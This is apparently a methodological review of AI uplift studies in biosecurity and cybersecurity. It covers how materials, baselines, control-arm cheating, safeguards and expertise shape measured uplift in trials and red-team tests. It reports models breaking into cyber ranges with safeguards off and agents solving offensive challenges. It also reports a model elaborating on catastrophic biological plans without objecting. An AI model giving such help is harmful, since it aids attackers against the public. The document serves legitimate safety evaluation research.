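| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | 1.5 |

With five people per arm, each person changes the arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. Even the largest gap, which was on the first attempt, would arise by chance about one time in four if AI made no difference. The team says only that the results are consistent with an effect. The pilot tested whether beginners could carry out a short procedure with parts that were known to work. It did not test whether they could find the parts, make the construct or equip a room.

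The team found the task too easy to reveal much because most people in the control arm finished it. For future studies, it suggests adding obstacles, such as incomplete supplies or mislabeled samples, that people without AI might find hard to diagnose. This would avoid a ceiling on success, but researchers who choose an obstacle because people without AI will struggle with it have partly chosen the uplift they will measure. The team also advises starting from a description of the actor and giving participants the equipment and supplies that such a person would have, which is safer.

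### Which way the error runs

Suppose that s is the chance of succeeding at the bench once a person has the materials, and m is the chance of getting the materials. Write s₀ and m₀ for people without AI, and s₁ and m₁ for people with it. A study that supplies the materials measures s₁ − s₀ and s₁ ÷ s₀. For people who have to get their own materials, the uplift is:

- Difference = m₁s₁ − m₀s₀
- Ratio = (m₁ ÷ m₀) × (s₁ ÷ s₀)

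As in the three-step example, a study that supplies the materials usually overstates the difference in success rates between people with and without AI. It understates the ratio of those rates if AI helps people get the materials, and overstates it if AI sends them after the wrong ones.

The study's difference can also be too low. A little algebra shows that this happens when

s₁ ÷ s₀ < (1 − m₀) ÷ (1 − m₁)

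The right-hand side is the share of people who fail to get the materials without AI, divided by the share who fail with it. If AI raises the chance of getting them from 10% to 20%, the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. So if AI improves success at the bench by less than 12.5% in relative terms, a study that supplies the materials understates both the gain in percentage points and the ratio of success with AI to success without it.

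The table applies this to the Active Site trial. It starts from the 6.6% success rate without AI and considers two cases at the bench, one with the team's estimated effect of 1.32 for the core sequence and one with no effect. The chances of getting materials are invented.

| Materials | If AI multiplies bench success by 1.32 | If AI makes no difference at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply them | 2.1 points, ratio 1.32 | 0 points, ratio 1 |
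| One person in ten gets them, with or without AI | 0.2 points, ratio 1.32 | 0 points, ratio 1 |
| AI raises the chance from 10% to 20% | 1.1 points, ratio 2.64 | 0.7 points, ratio 2 |

In the middle column, supplying the materials exaggerates the gain in points. In the right-hand column, the trial finds no gain and misses all of the AI's help with materials. The common caution that a well-stocked laboratory overstates the AI's benefit therefore applies to studies that find a gain. If a study finds no gain, any error from supplying the materials understates the AI's effect, unless the AI makes people worse at getting materials.

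AI could raise the chance of getting materials without making any one source easier to use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models an attack on a computer system as a chain of steps that must all succeed, though the attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. Getting materials can be modeled the same way. If a person knows of one source that offers a 10% chance, and AI points out a second, independent source with the same chance, the chance that at least one works rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

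They also define the chance of success at each step as the chance for people who have completed the earlier steps, so s should be the success rate among people who could have got the materials. The Active Site trial measured it among everyone, including people who could not have got them. The clustering of successes in the trial suggests that some people are good at several things, so those who can find materials may also be better than average at using them. If so, 6.6% is too low a starting point for them. The trial doesn't show whether their uplift would be larger or smaller.

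There is also no good estimate of m to put into the formulas. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common danger thresholds for AI companies, they produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biology too limited to support a number.

### A lone novice, a funded group and a laboratory employee

For a lone novice, who has to find, pay for and house everything, the trial's gain in points is probably too high if AI helps much at the bench, and its ratio may be too low. The size of the error depends on how scarce the materials are, which researchers disagree about. The Los Alamos team argues that, unlike nuclear weapons, biological threats require equipment and supplies that people of modest means can obtain, which leaves skill as one of the main barriers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also says the remaining barriers for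 non-experts are practical know-how and experimental skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds access to controlled materials and equipment, but notes that some of the technology is getting cheaper. If the Los Alamos team is right, m is already high for a determined person and the correction is small.

A study can include materials without letting anyone buy them by scoring how people plan to get them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which 139 people with some biology education planned an attack from the viewpoint of a lone actor with $7,500. Each plan had to cover materials, equipment and helpers, and experts scored every stage without knowing which plans involved AI. The study found no meaningful uplift in biology at any stage, including getting materials.

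This is some evidence that the model, an early version that Amazon had not yet released, was not a great help with acquisition. But the researchers counted a gain only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned with AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan, so they could have failed to count a modest improvement. The scores are also experts' guesses about whether a plan would work, and Gupta and colleagues call this their most fundamental limitation.

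Other planning studies leave out materials entirely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection acknowledges that its small planning trial did not capture access to materials or equipment, or whether the plans would work. It still concludes that neither of the two models tested offers novices material uplift. Because the trial was small and left out one of the main obstacles, drawing no conclusion would have been more justified.

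A funded group can buy what it needs, so m is close to 1 with or without AI, and a study that supplies the materials sets this input at about the right level. But a study of novices does not match such a group, which can hire someone who already has the skills and would have little reason to rely on novices. The group might also pay someone else to do the work. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated "cloud" laboratory carry it out. The laboratory would supply both the equipment and the hands-on skill, removing most of the barriers that held back the Active Site participants. The difference AI made would then depend mainly on the quality of the design, which the trial did not measure separately.

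A study that supplies a laboratory best represents an insider who already works in one. That person has the equipment and many of the materials, so AI has little to add at that step, and neither the difference nor the ratio needs much correction for it. But most laboratory workers are not novices, so the Active Site participants are a poor match for them in other ways. The Los Alamos volunteers, of whom there were only ten, come closer to an insider who is employed at a research institution but has never worked at a bench.

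### When the question is about skill alone

A defender of these studies could say that they measure skill, and that a test of skill should keep materials from affecting the result, just as a piano examiner provides the piano.

In medicine, *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) similarly distinguishes explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it works under usual ones. The tool scores nine features of a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), including how far the trial's resources and expertise differ from what is usually available. Loudon and colleagues consider both kinds of trial legitimate, but they worry that researchers who want to inform a practical decision often design an explanatory trial by default.

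By this standard, the defense is a good one for the question the Active Site team asked. Righetti writes that the trial directly addresses only whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not do otherwise. Supplying the materials also kept the trial to a feasible size. If only one participant in ten had been able to get them, the team would have needed about 2,800 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

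A null result at a well-supplied bench is also evidence about worse conditions, because a shortage of supplies is unlikely to make the same kind of AI help more effective. This argument would be stronger if conditions had been ideal throughout. The trial was explanatory in its resources but fairly pragmatic in its use of AI, since participants had only four hours of general training and then used the models however they liked.

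The defense is weaker on what counts as skill, because knowing which materials a task requires is itself a skill that AI might well improve. The Active Site trial tested this skill and the Los Alamos pilot did not, so the two studies of "skill alone" measured different skills.

Skill also depends on the equipment. When the Los Alamos team tested a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. An AI might give good advice about standard research laboratory machines and bad advice about old or improvised ones. Or it might be most useful with poor equipment, by suggesting ways to make do. In either case, the bench result s would change with the quality of the equipment, and a trial in one excellent laboratory measures s at only one level of quality.

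Researchers could test whether equipment changes the uplift from AI by randomly assigning both equipment and AI access, which would give four groups. This would be expensive. To detect a change in uplift as large as the uplift itself, they would need about twice as many people in each group, because the comparison combines four uncertain success rates instead of two. A two-group trial of 153 people would have to grow to about 600 people across four groups.

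A cheaper option is to keep the supplied laboratory and add an exercise in which participants choose, price and order harmless stand-ins from a mock catalog on a fixed budget. This would cover only part of what a real actor has to do, but it would give rough values for m with and without AI. Because the same participants would then do the laboratory work, it would also show whether the people who can find the materials are the ones who can use them.

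## Access to AI, information and targets

A task also depends on what people can reach: an AI model, a published paper, someone to ask, a computer network. Researchers who design an uplift study have to settle four kinds of access:

- AI, including which models participants can use, whether the models' safeguards are on, and how much use is allowed
- information, especially what the control arm can look up
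- other people who could help
- the target, meaning the system or problem that participants tackle, including how well defended it is and where they start

Researchers can set most of these inputs with a rule or a browser setting, which costs far less than equipping a laboratory but can change the measured uplift just as much.

### Several models and up to 13 hours

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the computer-based study reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The study had 57 novices in two groups. Ten had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as degrees in English or film, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had technical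 backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

The tasks came from eight benchmarks. On four of these, participants had up to 90 minutes per question, and the longest task, a virology design problem, allowed 13 hours. Participants with AI could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic side by side, plus a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, which they could run once an hour. Earlier studies had mostly tested one model at a time. Comparing several models' answers is closer to how someone outside a study could work, but it means the researchers can't tell how much any one model contributed.

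The study's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points, so novices with AI gave about 3.4 times as many correct answers. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as success becomes more common. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, a ratio of 4 but an odds ratio of 6.

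Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, though everyone in both arms scored zero on one of the coding tasks. The ten people in the first group gave all the answers on six of the benchmarks, so the study includes few novices despite its many questions.

### The paper both arms received

The exception was the 13-hour virology task, on which the control arm averaged 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. For this task, the researchers gave both arms the published paper describing the method they needed, and two hours to study it. They write that this "likely compresses" the possible uplift, because participants had to interpret the paper but did not have to find it.

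Suppose that 20% of people without AI would find the right paper and 80% of people with AI would, and that half of those who have the paper go on to produce a good design, with or without AI. Then 10% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm succeed, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If the researchers give everyone the paper, 50% of each arm succeeds and the uplift is zero, because finding the paper was the only step the AI improved. Supplying laboratory materials, by contrast, often raises the measured uplift.

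There is some evidence that finding the paper was a large part of the job. When the researchers ran AI models on the task without a human and without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. One control participant said AI seemed less necessary on this task than on others because there was little information to retrieve. But only about 15 people did the task, and the AI may instead have been poor at the design work. The control arm did better on three of the six parts and the AI arm on one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the paper to a random half of each arm.

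Published answers can shrink uplift in the same way. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

### What the control arm can look up

Participants in most control arms can use the internet, but search engines now answer many questions with AI. Control participants in the Scale AI study were told to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones and used firewalls to block the summaries and every other AI tool they knew of.

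Controls can also cheat. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses the AI and benefits as much as the AI arm does, then:

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If the true success rate is 5% without AI and 17% with it, and a fifth of the control arm breaks the rules and uses AI, the control arm's success rate rises to 7.4%. The measured difference between the arms then falls from 12 percentage points to 9.6, and the ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.3.

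In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to using AI occasionally, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but that would only shrink a difference between the arms, so it would not explain why the AI arm did slightly worse. In the Scale AI study, the researchers logged all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most of those doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers.

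The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested remedies including monitoring the control arm, restricting its devices, and offering an "amnesty" after the study so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Several preferred giving participants incentives to follow the rules over relying only on detection. An amnesty is easy to run and would help researchers estimate c, though only from participants willing to confess.

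### Choosing a baseline

Blocking all AI in the control arm is not always the right choice, because fewer people now work without it. One of the experts gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so the measured benefit depends on whether the control arm keeps autocomplete.

The table gives invented success rates for people using a new model to complete a task. The model is the same in every row.

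| What the control arm has | Control arm | With the new model | Uplift in points | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with all AI blocked | 5% | 17% | 12 | What AI has added in total |
| Ordinary search, including AI summaries | 9% | 17% | 8 | What the model adds to free search |
| Last year's model | 14% | 17% | 3 | What releasing this model adds |

A company deciding whether to release the model has good reason to look at the bottom row, since last year's model is already available. A government asking how much the threat has grown since chatbots appeared needs the top row. Comparing figures from different rows causes problems, and so does looking only at the bottom row. Suppose a new model each year adds three points to the success rate, raising it from 5% to 8%, 11%, 14% and finally 17%. A company that compares each model with the last, and acts only on a gain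 of five points or more, will never act, although the total gain is 12 points. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers could avoid it by also reporting uplift against a baseline that stays the same from year to year, although a control arm with no AI will look less and less like ordinary life.

The baseline can also be a more skilled person. On two of its benchmarks, the Scale AI study allows both comparisons:

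| Benchmark | Novices without AI | Experts without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |

On two benchmarks, novices with AI beat novices without it by 31 and 23 points, and beat experts by 10 and 5.5 points. They also beat experts on one of the two other benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison with experts is less fair than the one between novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

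### People to ask

Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial could read forums such as Reddit but could not post on them or use email or messaging apps. These limits suit a study of someone who is hiding a plan and can't ask strangers for advice. They also remove a substitute for AI, so AI would probably have helped less if participants could have called a knowledgeable friend. In the Los Alamos pilot, by contrast, both arms could get help from experts.

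Participants with AI can also pass on useful tips to the control arm. The control arm then benefits from the AI too, and the measured uplift shrinks as it does with cheating. Hong and colleagues had the two arms work in separate rooms. That is harder to arrange in a school or an office, where people normally share what they learn.

### Safeguards on and off

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers can sometimes arrange to test a model with some of these safeguards switched off. The Active Site trial used models without safety classifiers, while participants in the Scale AI study encountered the safeguards.

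With safeguards off, a study measures what the model could add for someone the safeguards do not stop, such as a thief with a copy of the model. AISI says it disables safeguards in its cyber tests to assess the models' maximum capability, and that the public does not get the models in this form. With safeguards on, a study measures what the released product adds for people like the participants. This better indicates the current risk from ordinary users, but the company can change the safeguards at any time. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would.

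Researchers need three arms to measure how much uplift safeguards prevent. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, 11% with an AI that has safeguards, and 17% with the same AI without them. The AI adds 12 percentage points without safeguards and 6 with them, so the safeguards prevent 6 points of uplift. With only the first two arms, researchers could not tell a weak model from a strong one with good safeguards.

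Safeguards do not explain why the Scale AI study found a large gain and the Active Site trial did not, because the Scale AI participants were the ones who had to deal with them.

Researchers have less reliable figures on how often participants meet refusals. In the Scale AI study, 10.4% of the AI group reported difficulty with safeguards. The researchers conclude from the other 89.6% that safeguards barely hinder misuse, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. An AI system produced the figure by labeling participants' written comments, so a person who met refusals but didn't mention them counts as having had no difficulty. A separate label, for refusals by a model, was applied to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the control arm, who were not supposed to be using AI. Either the label often picked up something else or some of the controls were using AI. The researchers logged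 nearly every query, so counting refusals in the logs would give a more reliable figure. The RAND cyber trial also recorded refusals.

Refusals also affect tests of AI alone. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the average for AI alone on that task reflects refusals as well as ability.

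Safeguards can change during a study, too. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a publicly available model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If every participant gets the update at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some of them get it, people in the same arm are using different AIs. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for the whole study. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them, on days 28 and 35 of their 39-day trial, so they measured the effect of the best models available that summer from three companies.

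### A network without defenders

In cyber studies, the target is usually a cyber range, a simulated network built for practicing attacks. One interviewed expert worried about whether these networks are realistic enough, since uplift on an unrealistic one would matter little. Results on a range depend on how well protected the network is, whether anyone is defending it, and how much access the attacker starts with.

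AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test in which those conditions matter a great deal. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Three OpenAI models attacked it without human help:

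| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI cautioned at the time that its ranges were easier targets than many real networks, partly because nobody was defending them.

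The Zero Energy result also comes with three conditions, listed in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026): the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All three made the attack easier than it would be for a member of the public using the released model against a well-run company. Security staff might have noticed an intruder during runs that typically lasted 15 hours or more. Rerunning the test with the error corrected would show how much the head start mattered.

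Some attackers would meet some of these conditions anyway. A thief with a copy of the model would not face the company's safeguards, and a small firm may have nobody watching its network at night. If such a thief attacked such a firm, the result would need much less correction, though it would still need correcting for the head start.

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval for the success rate from about 74% to 100%. That interval reflects only random variation between runs under the same conditions. More runs would narrow it but would not show what would happen if a security team were on duty.

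OpenAI's own tests show how much the safeguards condition could matter. *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra, which did far better on the range with its safeguards off, is also much more likely to refuse when they are on. Judging by the range alone, Astra is clearly the more dangerous model. It is less clear which model is more dangerous in the hands of a public user, because that depends on how much useful help gets through, which a refusal rate for single requests does not measure.

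In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested whether models can autonomously discover and exploit a way into the network. It tested AI alone, with no control arm, so it gives no uplift figure. The uplift would depend on who was using the model. A beginner who would certainly fail without AI might gain nearly 100 percentage points by starting the model and waiting. A professional team that would have broken in anyway would not raise its success rate, though it might save weeks of work.

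A person with AI may also do worse than the AI alone. On LAB-Bench, one of the biology benchmarks in the Scale AI study, novices with AI scored 42.2%, while the best model working alone scored 60.5%. A beginner has fewer chances to interfere with an attack that the model runs from start to finish, but researchers would have to give people the same network, with and without the model, to measure the effect.

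## Expertise in the subject and in using AI

A virologist who has never used a chatbot has subject expertise but little AI skill, and the reverse may be true of a student who uses chatbots every day. Researchers usually sort participants by subject expertise alone and call them novices or experts. But two novices can get very different results from the same AI if one of them asks better questions or is quicker to doubt the answers.

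Subject expertise and skill in using AI both help people check an AI's advice. Someone who knows that chatbots sometimes invent figures might ask for a source, while a subject expert might see at once that a figure is impossible.

Checking matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and an AI gives correct advice 90% of the time. A person who follows all the advice has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of success. A second person notices nine out of ten mistakes and asks again, with the same 90% chance of a correct answer. That person gets correct advice on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 98.1% of the steps and has a 0.981¹⁰, or about 83%, chance of success. A benchmark of single steps would score the AI at 90% whichever person was using it.

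### Beginners, experts and the people in between

Uplift can be small for beginners because they can't use or check the advice, and for experts because they don't need it. A simple model shows how both can happen. Let k be the chance that a person knows what to do without AI. Let u be the chance that a person who doesn't know gets correct help from the AI and understands it. Let h be the chance that a person can carry out the rest of the task once they know what to do.

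- Without AI: k × h
- With AI: (k + (1 − k) × u) × h
- Uplift: (1 − k) × u × h

The uplift is small if any of its three factors is small. Beginners have a lot to learn, so 1 − k is large, but their u and h are low. Experts have high u and h but little left to learn.

The rival view is that experts gain most, because they can complete the steps that the AI doesn't help with. The table tests this with invented numbers for two tasks. Each person's u and h stay the same, and only k changes. Experts almost always know how to do the familiar task, but even they usually don't know how to do the unfamiliar one.

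| Person | u | h | Familiar task: k | Without AI → with AI | Unfamiliar task: k | Without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5% → 2.4% | 0.01 | 0.1% → 2.1% |
| Some training | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% → 38% | 0.1 | 5% → 32% |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 86% → 90% | 0.3 | 27% → 84% |

On the familiar task, beginners gain 2 points, people with some training gain 18, and experts gain 4. On the unfamiliar task, experts gain the most, at 57 points. So the two views are compatible if their supporters have different tasks in mind. On both tasks, beginners gain the most relative to their scores without AI, because those scores are close to zero.

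The model favors experts in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that an AI may also have less knowledge of an unfamiliar task, which would lower u for everyone.

### RAND's cyber trial

RAND's trial for AISI tested people at different skill levels on the same tasks, which few uplift studies do. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in networks, operating systems and software, and formed three attack chains, each made up of the steps in a whole attack.

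Almost nobody finished the harder chains. The uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant at any skill level. On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points from AI, while technical participants gained only 5.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained more because of "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker performers most. They call the evidence limited, and a rough calculation supports this. If novices and technical participants each made up half of the trial, each of the four groups had about 39 people. With success rates between 20% and 50%, the 95% interval around the difference between the two uplifts would extend 25 to 31 percentage points on either side. The observed difference is 13 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Technical participants may also have had less room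 to improve, if many of them could finish the easiest chain without help.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help at every step. They think AI gave novices basic skills, motivation to carry on, or both. The Active Site trial showed a similar pattern. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, but its members were no more likely to finish the core sequence.

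Help at the start adds little to the final success rate if later steps are the bottleneck. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing the first step from 40% to 80%, but the chance of completing the rest stays at 5%. The chance of finishing rises from 2% to 4%, and a trial of 157 people would almost certainly fail to detect this. If a better AI later raised the chance of completing the remaining steps to 50%, the same help at the start would raise the chance of finishing by 20 points, from 20% to 40%.

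AI's effect on motivation during onboarding is harder to generalize beyond the trial. A paid volunteer may give up on a confusing first question, and an AI that prevents this adds to the measured uplift, but a determined attacker would have kept going anyway. AI might still turn curious people into attackers by making the first hour less discouraging, and RAND recommends that AI companies focus on preventing their models from enabling new would-be attackers.

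Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference is statistically significant. AI may also have changed who finished. If it helped some weaker participants finish slowly, these figures understate how much time it saved the others.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND concludes that refusals made participants less efficient, so the trial tested models with safeguards that hindered some users. How much a refusal slows someone down probably also depends on their AI skill, since an inexperienced user may take the first refusal as final. Comparing refusals across skill levels would show whether the safeguards held back novices more than technical people.

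### The same challenges with an AI agent

In June 2026, five months after the trial ended, RAND published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Unlike a chatbot, which gives advice that a person has to carry out, an agent can run commands itself, look at the results and try something else.

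The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including the ones that almost nobody had finished in the trial, where participants had eight hours. Model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cybersecurity knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with unresponsive processes.

In at least one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which slightly weakens the figures for speed and cost. The case also suggests that an agent could take advantage of an earlier break-in that nobody had fully cleaned up.

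The retest changed the model and the way people used it at the same time, so it can't show which of the two made the difference:

| | Chatbot that advises a participant | Agent that acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2025 | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No result |
| Models from 2026 | No result | Solved every challenge in under an hour |

If the new models are much better at cyberattacks, novices might also do well using them as chatbots. If the agent made the difference, the models of 2025 may already have known enough, and participants may have failed because they could not carry out the advice or describe what they saw on the screen. RAND could fill the top right cell cheaply by running Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent, which would not require participants. The bottom left cell would require a new trial.

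The retest also had no novices and no control arm, so it is not an uplift study. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. The inference is reasonable because the prompts contained so little, but they acknowledge that some non-technical people would find the installation daunting. A small trial in which novices set up the agent themselves would test the inference.

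The earlier null result still holds for people given 2025 chatbots and eight hours. It was never good evidence about AI in general, and it went out of date within months. The retest also rules out the explanation that the harder chains were too difficult for any AI.

Agents may also change who gains most. If an agent succeeds with probability a regardless of who uses it, the uplift is a − k × h, which is largest for people who could do least without it. With a = 0.95 and the figures for the familiar task in the first table, the beginner gains about 94 percentage points, the person with some training 75, and the expert 9. Such an agent substitutes for expertise, whereas expertise partly complemented a chatbot because it helped people use the advice.

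This would hold only where the agent can do the whole job. The RAND challenges were undefended systems with known kinds of weakness. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. Against active defenders, a skilled operator might again get more out of the same agent than a beginner.

### What Active Site's data show about experience and use

The Active Site trial recruited only novices, but they differed in how much biology they had studied and how much they had used AI. Hong and colleagues tested whether these differences changed the effect of having AI, but only for growing cells, because it was the one core task that enough people completed.

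For each trait, they estimated the factor by which the AI's effect on the odds of success changed when the trait increased by one standard deviation. A factor of 1 means no change, and a factor below 1 means that people with more of the trait gained less from AI.

| Trait | Change in the AI's effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Prior experience with AI (self-reported) | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |
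| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |
| Number of YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 |

No trait had a statistically significant effect. Surprisingly, the estimate for prior AI experience suggests that people who had used AI more gained less from having it. But the interval runs from a fall of almost three-quarters to a small rise, so it supports almost no conclusion about AI skill.

The trial was too small for these tests. If AI raised the success rate on this task by 27 points among the more experienced half of the participants and did nothing for the other half, the difference would be very large. But with about 38 people in each of the four groups, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The trial narrowly failed to detect the overall effect of AI on growing cells, and a difference between two effects is harder to detect than either effect alone.

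A larger trial of the same kind would still provide little evidence about experts. The average participant scored about 5 out of 30 on Hong and colleagues' scale of biology experience. If AI helped people with scores of 3 and 8 equally, that would not show what it would do for someone who scores 25.

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on a photo of their cells or of an unfamiliar machine. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

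Heavier AI use did not predict success. Each standard deviation of extra use multiplied the odds of growing cells successfully by 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploaded images, the figure was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between more AI use and better results, and suggest that participants may have needed better prompting skills.

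That may be right, but these data are weak evidence for it. Participants chose how much to use the AI, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit from use. The number of tokens also doesn't measure skill in using AI. A person who asks one precise question may get more from an AI than someone who pastes in the same error message 30 times.

The four hours of AI training before the trial set a minimum level of AI skill, but both arms had the same training, so its effect is unknown. Researchers could find out how much training matters by giving a random half of the AI arm a longer course with examples from the laboratory. They could also test everyone's AI skill beforehand on an unrelated task, which would measure skill better than asking how much they had used AI.

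Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to believe that it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them. Self-reported uplift therefore depends on when researchers ask and whether the person has tried the AI.

### Trials with trained biologists

AI companies have run several small studies with people who have doctorates in biology. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

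In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists without experience of weapons work had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants with AI used a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

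| Group | Size | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four. Going from seven failures to four is progress, but every group still scored zero when judged by whether the protocol would work, which is a floor effect like the one in RAND's harder chains.

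The groups are too small, and their conditions too different, for a close comparison. The biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than those with the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days to spend their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The control group had only six members, so one unusually good or bad protocol would change its average a lot.

The agent's runs averaged slightly fewer critical failures than the biologists who used the same model. The difference means little with only five runs, but there is no sign that the biologists' training improved on the model's work alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI alone also beat novices using AI on some tests.

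Anthropic ran a second exercise in which ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but all ten had the model, so it is closer to a red-team study. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant started from an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without objecting. By contrast, Anthropic reports that specialists in the field could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, and it says the model multiplies abilities people already have.

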